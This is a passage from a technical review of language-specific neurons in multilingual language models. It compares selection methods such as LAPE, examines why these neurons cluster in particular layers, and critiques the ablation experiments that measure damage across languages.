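Here $h_k$ is the vector of one text, and $v_k$ and $v_c$ are the average vectors for languages *k* and *c*. If the moved vectors lie close to the vectors of the real translations in language *c*, the other languages are well aligned with *c*. In LLaMA-2 70B, similarity was clearly higher with English as the target than with any other language. In the largest BLOOM model, several languages scored high, including English and Chinese.

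This is fairly weak evidence about neurons. Both vectors in each comparison contain $v_c$, so their similarity also rises when a language's average vector is long relative to the differences between its texts. BLOOM's neuron counts do not fit the explanation well either. Chinese has more neurons than Vietnamese in BLOOM 7B, even though the training data contained six times as much Chinese as Vietnamese.

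The other explanation is that LAPE misses English neurons whose gate values are mostly negative on English text. Ablations of Llama-3.1-8B in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) support this. Replacing the activations of the overlap method's 188 English neurons with their averages over six other languages raised the negative log-likelihood of English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats. The probability of the correct token fell to about 23% of its former value, on a geometric average. On FLORES+, a set of translated sentences, the increase was 1.87 nats. The same intervention on LAPE's 61 English neurons added only 0.004 nats on Wikipedia.

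In a control experiment, moving an equal number of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations added 0.010 nats, so the size of the change does not explain the damage. The effect for English neurons was even larger in Aya-23-8B, a model built for multilingual use (1.84 nats), and smaller in SmolLM3-3B (0.51) and Qwen3-4B (0.56).

However, setting the 188 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero added only 0.011 nats. Zero is close to these neurons' average on English, while the replacement average switches many of them on. The replacement experiment therefore shows that English predictions get much worse when neurons that normally respond to other languages become active, but not that the model relies on anything these neurons add to the residual stream when it reads English.

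The counts for all seven languages suggest that both explanations are partly right:

| Language | LAPE | Overlap method, one language | Overlap method, several languages | Shared portion (overlap method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 76 | 29% |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 148 | 43% |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 376 | 93% |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 371 | 60% |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 220 | 26% |
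| French | 822 | 780 | 198 | 20% |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 84 | 8% |

Under LAPE, the language with the second-lowest count has seven times as many neurons as English. With the overlap method, English still has the lowest total, 264, but Vietnamese has only 1.3 times as many. English also has the lowest total in SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between English and the other languages therefore seems to come from how LAPE counts neurons, and the dominance of English may explain the smaller gap that remains.

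### Chinese, Japanese and the effect of the selection rule

Estimates of how many neurons Chinese and Japanese share range from almost none to most. In the smallest XGLM model, Kojima and colleagues found that the two languages, with 2,000 units each, shared 27 (1.4%), and that every pair of languages shared less than 5%. Tang and colleagues put the overlap between Chinese and Japanese at about 25%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap method linked 403 neurons to Chinese and at least 310 of those (77%) to Japanese as well.

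Both the models and the selection rules differ, but the rules probably matter more. Under Kojima's ranking, a unit scores high for Chinese only if its values are higher on Chinese texts than on Japanese ones. A unit that responds equally to both languages and to nothing else has an average precision of only about 0.5 for each, so it is unlikely to be among the top 1,000 for either. LAPE can select such a neuron because activity in two languages out of seven gives a low entropy of 0.69, and the overlap method has a separate class for it.

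Low overlap in the XGLM study is therefore largely a result of the method, and is weak evidence about whether the model keeps languages separate. Overlap exceeded the 5% limit in other models that Kojima and colleagues tested. French and Spanish shared 168 of 2,000 units (8.4%) in the smallest BLOOM model and 7% in the next size up.

Even a 5% overlap is well above chance. Two random sets of 2,000 units from the smallest XGLM model's 221,184 would have about 18 in common. In that model, French and Chinese shared the most units, 93, even though they are unrelated and use different scripts. One possible reason is that the sets also include each language's lowest-scoring units, so a unit whose activation rises on Chinese and falls on French would count as shared.

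Interventions give better evidence that Chinese and Japanese share neurons. Replacing the activations of the 27 Chinese-only neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss on Chinese text by 0.009 nats. Doing the same to the 232 neurons that the overlap method assigned to only Chinese and Japanese raised it by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Most other pairs share much less. French and Spanish alone share 129 neurons, about 13% of the neurons linked to French.

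Both Tang's group and the 2026 paper attribute the Chinese–Japanese overlap to shared characters. This is plausible because Japanese uses many Chinese characters, but other kinds of sharing must have other causes. The largest group of shared English neurons pairs English with Chinese in Qwen3-4B, but combines English with French and Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. The paper attributes this difference to Qwen's training data, which contained much more Chinese. Training data can also limit sharing. In the smallest BLOOM model, whose builders did not include Japanese in its training data, Chinese and Japanese shared only 5 units, fewer than expected by chance.

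Tang and colleagues also report that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language. They base this on the damage from switching neurons off. Their neuron counts do not show the same trend, since the average selected neuron belongs to about 1.4 languages in LLaMA-2 7B and 1.5 in the 70B version.

### Language families and writing systems

Gurgurov and colleagues studied 21 languages, which let them compare sharing within and between language families. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish has 420 neurons and Danish has 431, and they share 290, more than two thirds of each set. (The paper's text gives slightly higher percentages that do not match its counts.) Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one neuron on average. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250 neurons, which is 69% of the Dutch set and 55% of the Afrikaans set. The Romance languages also overlap substantially. All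 these languages use the Latin alphabet and have many similar spellings, so some of the shared neurons may respond to word fragments that the languages have in common rather than to grammar.

Wang and colleagues found no such family pattern. In the upper layers of BLOOMZ-7B, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French. However, they counted every neuron active at the last token of a factual question, including those that preferred no language on average, and many of these neurons may respond to the question or the expected answer. German is also a poor test case because BLOOMZ is a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, which was not deliberately trained on German. The result does not contradict the high overlap between Swedish and Danish, but it shows that even when related languages share more selective neurons, they need not share more of all the neurons a model uses on a task.

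Gurgurov and colleagues also report that languages with non-Latin scripts have more specialised neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tibetan has 1,492, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, compared with 269 for French and 284 for German. They suggest that complex writing systems require dedicated neurons. Averages from their counts show that the difference depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Languages in Llama-3.1-8B | Average count, lowest 1% | Average count, lowest 5% |
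|---|---|---|
| Seven with non-Latin scripts | 706 | 2,629 |
| The same without Tibetan | 575 | 2,119 |
| Fourteen with the Latin script | 367 | 2,604 |

At 1%, the non-Latin languages have almost twice as many neurons as the Latin ones. At 5%, the averages are nearly equal, and the non-Latin average is lower without Tibetan. The other three models show the same reversal without Tibetan. Non-Latin languages therefore have more of the most selective neurons, but they don't clearly have more neurons that prefer them at least somewhat.

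The choice of languages probably explains part of this. The Latin-script group contains seven Germanic and four Romance languages, whose neurons often respond to a related language too, so they can fall outside the lowest 1%. Most of the non-Latin languages have no close relative in the study. Maltese and Turkish, which have no close relatives in the Latin-script group, also have high counts. Maltese, a Semitic language, has 617 neurons and Turkish has 476, compared with 400 for Arabic and 394 for Russian. A study with several languages in Devanagari or Cyrillic might find far fewer neurons for Hindi or Russian.

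### Culture neurons

A neuron that fires mostly on Danish text might respond to Danish customs and places rather than to the language. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried to separate culture neurons from language neurons in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, each paired with one culture.

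One study used LAPE on Wikipedia text to find language neurons, then applied the same entropy score to 69 datasets of proverbs, idioms, social norms, literature, dialects and survey answers to find culture neurons. It turned the survey questions and answers into statements, such as a German sentence meaning "Family is important in my life". In both cases it kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Removing a language's neurons from those of its culture left what the study calls pure culture neurons, which made up 56.7% of all culture neurons on average.

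Namazifard and Galke tested these sets of neurons by setting the neurons' activations to zero and measuring perplexity on 100,000 held-out tokens of cultural text per culture. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the pure culture neurons had about 76% of the effect of removing all culture neurons. Perplexity rose mainly on text from the matching culture, and removing random sets of similar size had almost no effect.

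The experiment shows that the neurons matter for this kind of text, but not that they represent culture. Each culture has only one language, so the experiment never varies culture while holding language fixed, as a comparison of Austrian and German texts would. The cultural datasets also differ from Wikipedia in style and genre, so a "pure culture" neuron might be responding to informal Danish or to Persian verse. And because the subtraction uses a fixed cut-off, a neuron in the lowest 0.9% on cultural text and the lowest 1.1% on Wikipedia counts as pure culture, although it is almost equally selective on both.

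Namazifard and Galke also found more language and culture neurons for Persian and Danish than for English, and took this as a sign that models use more capacity for languages with less data. English is a poor baseline for that claim because LAPE identifies few English neurons in every model discussed here.

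## Why do these neurons cluster in the first and last layers?

In LLaMA-2 70B, which has 80 layers, language-specific neurons lie mostly near the two ends. Using LAPE, Tang and colleagues counted about 7,000 in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They describe this as a skewed "U" shape. (A neuron linked to two languages counts twice in these figures.)

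Their full counts show that most of the early neurons are in one layer, while the late ones spread over more than thirty:

| Layers of LLaMA-2 70B | Share of neurons | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 24% | 2,062 |
| 5–47 | 12% | 99 |
| 48–76 | 45% | 532 |
| 77–80 | 19% | 1,645 |

The largest share is in layers 48 to 76, well before the output. The count reaches about 760 in layers 60 and 61, drops to about 360 by layer 68, and then climbs again to the end.

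Kojima and colleagues ranked units by average precision and found a similar pattern. In eight versions of XGLM, BLOOM and LLaMA-2, most of the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring units for each language were in the first and last few layers. The 1,000 units with scores around the median were mostly in the middle layers.

### The three-stage account

Both teams explain the pattern by dividing the model's work into three stages. Suppose a model has to complete the French sentence *Le contraire de « petit » est* ("The opposite of 'small' is"):

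1. The early layers convert the French tokens into vectors that represent their meaning in a form common to all languages.
2. The middle layers find the answer, "large", in that common form.
3. The late layers convert the answer back into French and raise the probability of the token *grand*.

On this account, the early and late layers need neurons for each language, and the middle layers need few.

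To look for a common form shared across languages, Tang and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 70B's vectors for translations of the same question at each layer. They used the same questions as in their test of English dominance. The similarity between translations rose quickly in the early layers, peaked where language-specific neurons were rare, and then fell gradually towards the output.

This fits the account, but it is a correlation across the layers of one model, so it does not show that the neurons cause the change in similarity. The measure also compares only translations. If the vectors of unrelated sentences become more alike in the middle layers too, part of the peak is not due to shared meaning.

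Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that the middle layers handle meaning independently of language. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the opposites of six words in nine languages and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answers. Some neurons contributed to answers about a particular word, such as "hot", in any of the languages, and others to answers about a particular scale, such as temperature. The word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the scale neurons were only in the middle.

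### English in the middle layers

The common form may be closer to English than to other languages. The main evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one, multiplying its vector by the output matrix to see which tokens get the highest probability.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to LLaMA-2 on tasks with non-English answers. In the early layers, the lens showed no sensible answer. The right answer appeared in the middle layers, but it was more probable in English than in the required language until near the last layer. They concluded that the model represents concepts in a space closer to English than to other languages, which is a weaker claim than saying it works in English words.

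Zhao and colleagues go further, proposing that models convert a question into English, reason in English, and then convert the answer back. When they sorted the tokens decoded at each layer into English and non-English, they saw non-English tokens give way to mostly English ones in the middle layers and return at the end. They also suggest that attention does the reasoning, while the feed-forward blocks supply knowledge stored in many languages.

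Their experiments on Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA-2, support part of this. They removed equal numbers of language-specific neurons from different groups of layers and tested reading comprehension:

| Layers affected | Change in English accuracy | Change in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.5 points | −7.9 points |
| Middle | −15.9 points | −15.3 points |
| Late | −0.4 points | −1.1 points |

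The early layers of Vicuna therefore matter much more for other languages than for English. The equal losses in the middle layers show that English depends on those neurons too, but not that the processing there is in English. These results call for some caution because Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries of each group of layers by tuning on the Chinese version of the same test.

Later results suggest that English is not always the main language of the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues also studied Chinese Llama, a LLaMA model adapted to Chinese, and found that Chinese was the main language of its middle layers, whatever the language of the question. The dominant language therefore seems to depend on training. Gurgurov and colleagues ran an automatic language classifier on logit-lens output, and their results only partly agreed with those of Wendler's group. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo,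 a few English tokens appeared in the first layers and persisted to the output, while tokens in the required language emerged mostly in the last few layers. In the more multilingual Aya-Expanse models, English was present in nearly every layer, and the required language was weakly present throughout.

The lens can also be misleading because it can only describe a vector using vocabulary tokens. If a vector represents the concept "large" in no particular language, the lens still outputs a token, and in a model trained mostly on English, the nearest token is likely to be English.

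### Could it just be token identity?

A simpler explanation for the clusters is that languages use different tokens. Neurons close to the embedding table or the output matrix have the most direct access to the token the model has just read or is about to predict. These neurons may therefore prefer one language even if they only recognise or promote groups of tokens and convert nothing between languages.

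Kojima and colleagues left the embedding table and output matrix out of their search because these are obviously language-specific. The layers next to them may inherit this property. To pass LAPE's threshold in LLaMA-2 70B, a neuron must fire on more than half of a language's tokens, so one that recognised only a single word would not qualify. But a neuron's fixed pattern can match thousands of embeddings if a language's tokens have something in common.

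Several findings show that selectivity near the ends can arise this way:

- *An untrained model.* *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) searched for neurons that respond to particular concepts. In a model with random weights, the first layer had the most of them, because the only available cue was that texts about the same concept share words. These were concept neurons, but shared words would identify a language at least as easily.
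- *A model of one language.* *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, an encoder trained only on Persian. The selected neurons were again concentrated in layer 2 and the top layers, and most were "Japanese" neurons. English, French, German and Turkish had few or none. ParsBERT had no reason to learn to convert Japanese into a common form. Its tokenizer was built for Persian, so it probably turns Japanese text into a narrow set of unusual tokens that are easy to detect.
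- *Neurons for single words.* In the antonym experiment, one first-layer neuron separated the English prompts perfectly from the rest. According to its automatically generated description, it responds to the word "Answer". Another first-layer neuron separated the German prompts perfectly and responds to "Ant", presumably from *Antwort*, the German for "answer".

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) found that, in texts mixing two languages, language pairs based on French shared more active neurons than pairs based on Chinese. In Aya-23, the gap was widest in the first layer. The paper attributes the gap to similarities between languages and writing systems, since French-based pairs also shared more neurons in a model adapted to Chinese.

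None of this rules out the three-stage account. A multilingual model could have both token detectors and neurons that convert meaning, and it could use the detectors as the first step of the conversion. At the output end, the two explanations are hard to separate at all, because writing French consists of giving French tokens a high probability. They differ more clearly about the early layers, where three kinds of test could help:

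- *Tokens that languages share.* *Final* is a word in both English and Spanish. A neuron that only recognises tokens should respond to it equally in both languages, at least in the first layer. A neuron that tracks the language should respond differently depending on the surrounding words.
- *Removal.* If early neurons convert each language into a common form, removing the French ones should make French sentences less similar to their translations in the middle layers. Removing an equal number of other early neurons should not.
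- *Untrained and single-language controls.* A count of early neurons in a multilingual model means more if a comparable model that never learned several languages has fewer.

The answer matters for methods that use these counts to guide model design. *NeuronMoE* (2026) extends models to new languages by adding "experts", extra sub-networks that process only some of the tokens, and gives more of them to layers with more language-specific neurons. It argues that a layer with 342 such neurons needs more capacity for language processing than a layer with 7, but this doesn't follow if many of the 342 only reflect which tokens are present.

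### How script affects depth

The per-language neuron counts in LLaMA-2 70B suggest that token identity matters most near the output. The last four layers hold 29% of the Chinese neurons and 24% of the Japanese ones, but only 14% to 16% of the neurons for French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which all use the Latin alphabet. The pattern reverses in the bulge in layers 54 to 67, which contains about a third of the French, Spanish and Indonesian neurons and a fifth of the Vietnamese ones, but only 12% to 13% of the Chinese and Japanese ones.

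One possible reason is that a neuron just before the output can promote Chinese characters without affecting most other languages. A neuron that promotes a fragment common to French, Spanish and English will be active in all three, so LAPE will not select it. Distinguishing French from Spanish requires information about the surrounding text, and the model may do this in earlier layers. This bulge begins 26 layers before the end, so closeness to the output matrix does not explain it well.

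Other models show a similar difference. Gurgurov and colleagues found that Chinese and Tibetan neurons were the most concentrated in deep layers. In the antonym experiment, 17 of the 20 neurons that Arora and colleagues list for Arabic are in the last eight layers, compared with 6 of 18 for Spanish.

The split by script is less clear in the second layer of LLaMA-2 70B. That layer holds 32% of the Vietnamese neurons and 23% of the Japanese ones, but 17% each of the Chinese and French ones. Vietnamese has many accented letters that none of the other languages use, which may explain its high share.

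### Models without an early cluster

Other studies have found clusters only near the output. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages and found the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B concentrated between the 18th and 29th of its 32 layers, with only small peaks earlier. The pattern was similar in their other three models, and they presented it as a departure from the earlier work. Namazifard and Galke also found that language and culture neurons tended to be in the upper layers of their four models.

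In three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow users' requests), Armstrong and colleagues found that Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, while English and code neurons were spread evenly. The English neurons may be spread evenly because the top-2% rule probably includes many neurons with only a mild preference for English. LAPE selects few English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, and 74% of them are in the first two and last four layers.

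Arora and colleagues report language neurons throughout Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a large peak in the final layers. Their method could easily produce a wide spread, because they used only 54 short prompts with the same structure, and a neuron at any depth can count as a language neuron if it responds to one recurring word. Zhao and colleagues found a nearly even distribution across the feed-forward blocks of Mistral, with a dip in the middle only for attention. But their method, PLND, does not compare languages when it selects neurons, so this distribution may partly reflect where generally important neurons are.

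### Model, method, tuning or languages?

The choice of languages explains little of the disagreement. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B with the seven languages Tang and colleagues used, and Gurgurov's group applied it to the same model with 21 languages and a different corpus. Both found few language-specific neurons in the early layers and a peak around the 29th layer. The first paper calls its result U-shaped, although the first five layers contain only 4% of the neurons, so part of the disagreement is about wording.

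The late concentration does not require instruction tuning either, since the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo show it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that tuning moves early, input-side processing into parts of the model that all languages share, but they tested only tuned models and call their comparison with Tang's results indirect. Tuning might still strengthen the late concentration. Testing this would require counting neurons in the same model before and after tuning.

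The model itself makes a large difference. The following figures all come from LAPE, Wikipedia text and base models, with the same seven languages except that BLOOM's omit Japanese:

| Model | Layers | Neurons in first five layers | Neurons in last five layers | Five layers' share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | 27% | 23% | 16% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 28% | 17% | 13% |
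| LLaMA-2 70B | 80 | 24% | 22% | 6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 12% | 41% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4% | 49% | 16% |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | 0% | 89% | 17% |

Only the LLaMA-2 models have a clear early cluster. SmolLM3-3B has two early layers with many of these neurons, but its first five layers together hold slightly fewer than they would if the neurons were spread evenly across layers. BLOOM 7B has none in its first four layers, even though Tang and colleagues used it as further support for their general findings. This is a problem for both explanations of the early cluster. Every multilingual model processes several languages and receives token embeddings in its first layer, so both explanations predict an early cluster in all of them.

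The detection method may explain why LAPE finds no early-layer cluster in BLOOM. Kojima and colleagues found both clusters in smaller BLOOM models, using a score that does not require neurons to fire often. LAPE uses one firing threshold for the whole model, so if neurons in BLOOM's early layers are rarely above zero, none can qualify, however selective they are. The difference in model size could also explain the discrepancy.

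The same explanation does not work for Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap method has no firing threshold, yet only 5% of the single-language neurons it identifies are in the first five layers, and 66% are in the last five, a larger share than with LAPE.

Vocabulary size is another possible cause, which none of these papers tests. LLaMA-2 has only 32,000 tokens, so it cuts most non-English words into small fragments, and its early layers may need many neurons to reassemble them. The models that lack a large early cluster have larger vocabularies. Llama-3.1 and SmolLM3 have about 128,000 tokens, BLOOM has about 250,000, and Mistral-Nemo and Aya-Expanse have more than 100,000 each. Kojima's results count somewhat against this idea, because XGLM and the smaller BLOOM models also have vocabularies of about 250,000 and still showed an early cluster. However, even tiny differences can raise average precision,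 and in the first layers a difference in word frequencies could be enough to produce one. A fair test would train two models on the same text with different vocabularies.

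## What does a model lose when a language's neurons are switched off?

A model may not need the neurons that respond most to a language. To find out, researchers switch off one language's neurons and test the model in several languages.

### Reading a damage matrix

They usually present the results as a damage matrix. Each row stands for the language whose neurons they ablate, and each column for the language they test. A made-up matrix for three languages, showing the rise in negative log-likelihood in nats, might look like this:

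| Neurons removed | Vietnamese text | French text | English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| French | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Random, same number | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The diagonal values, which run from 0.69 to 0.25, measure the damage to the language whose neurons were switched off. High values only on the diagonal count against two explanations that a single large value would leave open. The whole first row would be high if the Vietnamese neurons mattered for every language, and the whole first column would be high if the model handled Vietnamese so badly that any ablation harmed it.

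The random row shows how much harm comes from removing that many neurons, whichever ones they are, and the harm can be large. When Armstrong and colleagues removed a random 2% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, its score on an English maths test fell from 37.3% to 29.3%. Without this baseline, almost any set of that size would seem important for maths.

Switching off a random set of neurons usually does far less overall damage than switching off the same number of selected neurons. A badly damaged model may fail at many things for reasons unrelated to the function under study. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), which compares damaged models with human brain activity, therefore recommends also varying the number of parameters removed and comparing sets that harm general text prediction equally. Some studies of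 language neurons vary the number switched off, but their main comparison is still with random sets.

### Predicting text

Tang and colleagues set the activations of LAPE neurons to zero and measured perplexity on a million tokens of recent Wikipedia text per language. In LLaMA-2 7B, the large increases were mostly in the language whose neurons had been removed. When they selected neurons by mean activation instead of firing rate, the effects were less specific to the target language, and removing the Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. LAPE gave similar results in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. The clearest exception was Chinese and Japanese, where removing either language's neurons harmed the other.

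Armstrong and colleagues (August 2026) found much larger effects with larger sets. For English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, they set the top 2% of neurons to zero and subtracted the damage from an equally large random set. The averages, in nats, cover all four domains:

| Model | Neurons in each set | Damage on the diagonal | Damage off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,017 | 1.82 | −0.012 |
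| Llama-3.2-3B | 4,587 | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 9,175 | 3.37 | +0.006 |

An increase of 1.82 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 6, and 3.37 nats divides it by about 29. The largest increase was 8.58 nats, for Chinese in Mistral, while the same ablation changed the loss on English by only 0.013 nats. Guessing uniformly among Mistral's 32,768 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 nats, so if the model's original loss on the Chinese text was about 2 nats, removing these neurons made it no better than guessing.

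Two of the off-diagonal averages are negative, which means that removing a set harmed the other domains slightly less than removing random neurons did. This is expected of selective neurons, because a neuron that responds more strongly to Chinese is relatively inactive on English text. The paper's headline ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal damage, up to 595:1, is therefore a poor summary, because when the off-diagonal average is close to zero, a tiny change in it can double the ratio.

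The four sets of neurons barely overlap, which Armstrong and colleagues also take as evidence that training gives each domain its own neurons. The highest Jaccard overlap is 0.0029, for Spanish and Chinese in Mistral. However, ranking neurons by share makes such low overlap almost inevitable. A neuron's four shares add up to 1, so a neuron with a Chinese share of 0.55 can have a Spanish share of at most 0.45. Two random sets, each containing 2% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.010, more than three times the highest value in the study.

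The paper's comparison with academic subjects confirms that low overlap between sets of neurons is weak evidence of specialization. Ranking neurons by their share for each subject also gave nearly separate sets, but removing those neurons did not cause clearly selective damage. The evidence for language-specific neurons therefore comes from the damage matrix. The comparison between subjects and languages is not entirely fair, however, because the subject tests measured multiple-choice accuracy and the language tests measured text prediction.

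The paper gives conflicting figures for how much of the possible damage comes from the top 2% of neurons. The figure is about 94% across all domains and models in the introduction, but averages 72% in the results section. For Chinese in Mistral, removing 2% of neurons did 91.6% as much damage as removing 20%. Chinese is one of the domains where damage levels off earliest, so an average of 94% is hard to believe. The 72% figure is more plausible, and would mean that over a quarter of the damage appears only when more than 2% of neurons are removed.

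The paper also concludes that larger models rely more on these neurons. But it tested only one model from each of three families, so other differences between the models could explain the trend. Removing the top 0.5% of neurons for Chinese worsened Mistral's performance by 6.09 nats and Qwen's by only 0.57. Qwen's developers used far more Chinese text in training, which may have given the model more ways to process the language.

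### Zero or another language's average

Both teams replaced activations with zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) instead uses each neuron's average over the other languages. With this replacement, the neurons it selects in Llama-3.1-8B did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES+. The paper also gives results with zero, which show how much of this advantage depends on the replacement value. The table shows the damage to each language on Wikipedia text, in nats:

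| Language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, average | Overlap method, zero | Overlap method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
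| Mean | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.20 |

Setting the LAPE neurons to zero does slightly more damage in total than setting the overlap method's neurons to zero, but there are about one and a half times as many LAPE neurons. The overlap method's advantage per neuron falls from 4.9 times to about 2.4 times. The advantage also varies between models. With average replacement, switching off the overlap method's neurons causes a mean of 1.40 nats of damage in SmolLM3-3B, against 0.59 for LAPE's. In Qwen3-4B, the figures are 1.85 for the overlap method and 1.61 for LAPE.

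The paper's table does not support its claim that the choice of replacement matters mainly for English, with similar damage either way in other languages. When the replacement is the average instead of zero, damage rises elevenfold for the overlap method's Spanish neurons and fourfold for its French neurons.

The Spanish result is puzzling because the replacement value for these neurons averages −0.01, so the two interventions may be nearly the same for most of them. Much of the harm could come from the 2% of Spanish neurons, about a dozen, whose activation is usually negative on Spanish text. If they are normally active on other languages, average replacement switches them on, as it does with many English neurons, and they could then push the model towards another language. Ablating that dozen separately would test this.

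Some of the damage from average replacement may come from a misleading signal rather than from the loss of something the model needs, as with the English neurons. Comparisons between studies therefore need care, including those with *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, which sets some groups of neurons to zero and others to another language's average.

The choice between zero and average replacement should matter less for neurons whose activations are normally near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested both methods on units involved in grammar. The accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations often differ from zero.

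The effect of removing LAPE neurons also depends heavily on the language. When the neurons' activations are replaced with zero, Llama-3.1-8B loses 1.72 nats on Japanese but only 0.07 on Spanish, although the Japanese set of neurons is just 1.4 times as large. Spanish may rely more on neurons that it shares with English and French. The effect on Spanish also differs between models, since Qwen3-4B loses 0.82 nats.

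### Writing answers and summaries

To test how well a damaged model writes, Tang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 70B open-ended questions in six languages. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons removed | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.42 |
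| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 3.59 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 3.34 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.59 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 2.84 |

Each language scores lowest when its own neurons are switched off. Chinese, for example, falls from 4.30 to 2.46. But the damage is less selective than the perplexity results suggest. Relative to the random row, scores fall by an average of 1.4 points in the matching language and 0.6 points in the others. Switching off the Spanish neurons harms French answers almost as much as switching off the French neurons does.

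In one example, Tang and colleagues asked the model in simplified Chinese to describe its feelings and the view from the top of Mount Everest. After they switched off the Chinese neurons, it answered mostly in traditional characters, added a sentence in English and inserted Latin letters into the Chinese name of the mountain. It could still write Chinese and answered the question. Some of the switched-off neurons may therefore have been tied to simplified characters rather than to Chinese, though a single answer is weak evidence.

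*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar result in Llama 3 8B for neurons that appear to move the model's internal representation towards the output language. With the top 1,000 of these neurons switched off, the model often produced gibberish, but it sometimes wrote coherent text in another language, such as English, that still fitted the question.

Zhao and colleagues found even more severe damage to writing. They deactivated the neurons selected by PLND, about 0.13% of the total by their broad definition of a neuron, and asked two chat models to summarise news articles. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary:

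| Model and neurons removed | French | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 14.2 | 61.1 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| Vicuna, random | 14.1 | 61.6 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| Vicuna, selected | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Mistral, none | 15.2 | 56.4 | 10.6 | 21.0 |
| Mistral, random | 15.4 | 55.9 | 10.2 | 21.2 |
| Mistral, selected | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The selected neurons are clearly essential for this task, but the table shows only how switching off a language's neurons affects performance in that same language. It does not show whether a model without its French neurons can still summarise Chinese articles. Since PLND does not compare languages, that remains an open question.

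When Zhao and colleagues removed language-specific neurons from only the last two or three layers, summarization scores in languages other than English fell by just 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral, while English scores barely changed. Most of the collapse therefore requires damage to earlier layers, even though the researchers expected the last layers to be responsible for writing in each language.

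### Answering questions

When Zhao and colleagues removed a language's neurons, reading comprehension sometimes fell mainly in that language and sometimes fell about as much in English. Removing Chinese neurons from Mistral's early layers lowered accuracy by 9.4 points in Chinese and 0.3 points in English. Removing Spanish neurons from Vicuna's middle layers lowered accuracy by 27.1 points in Spanish and 28.0 points in English.

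They also checked whether neurons shared with English explain the losses in other languages. In Mistral, they removed all language-specific neurons except those in the attention blocks of the middle layers. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 8.0 points in other languages but not in English. When they left the neurons shared with English in place, accuracy in other languages still fell by 6.1 points, so most of the loss comes from neurons that are not shared with English.

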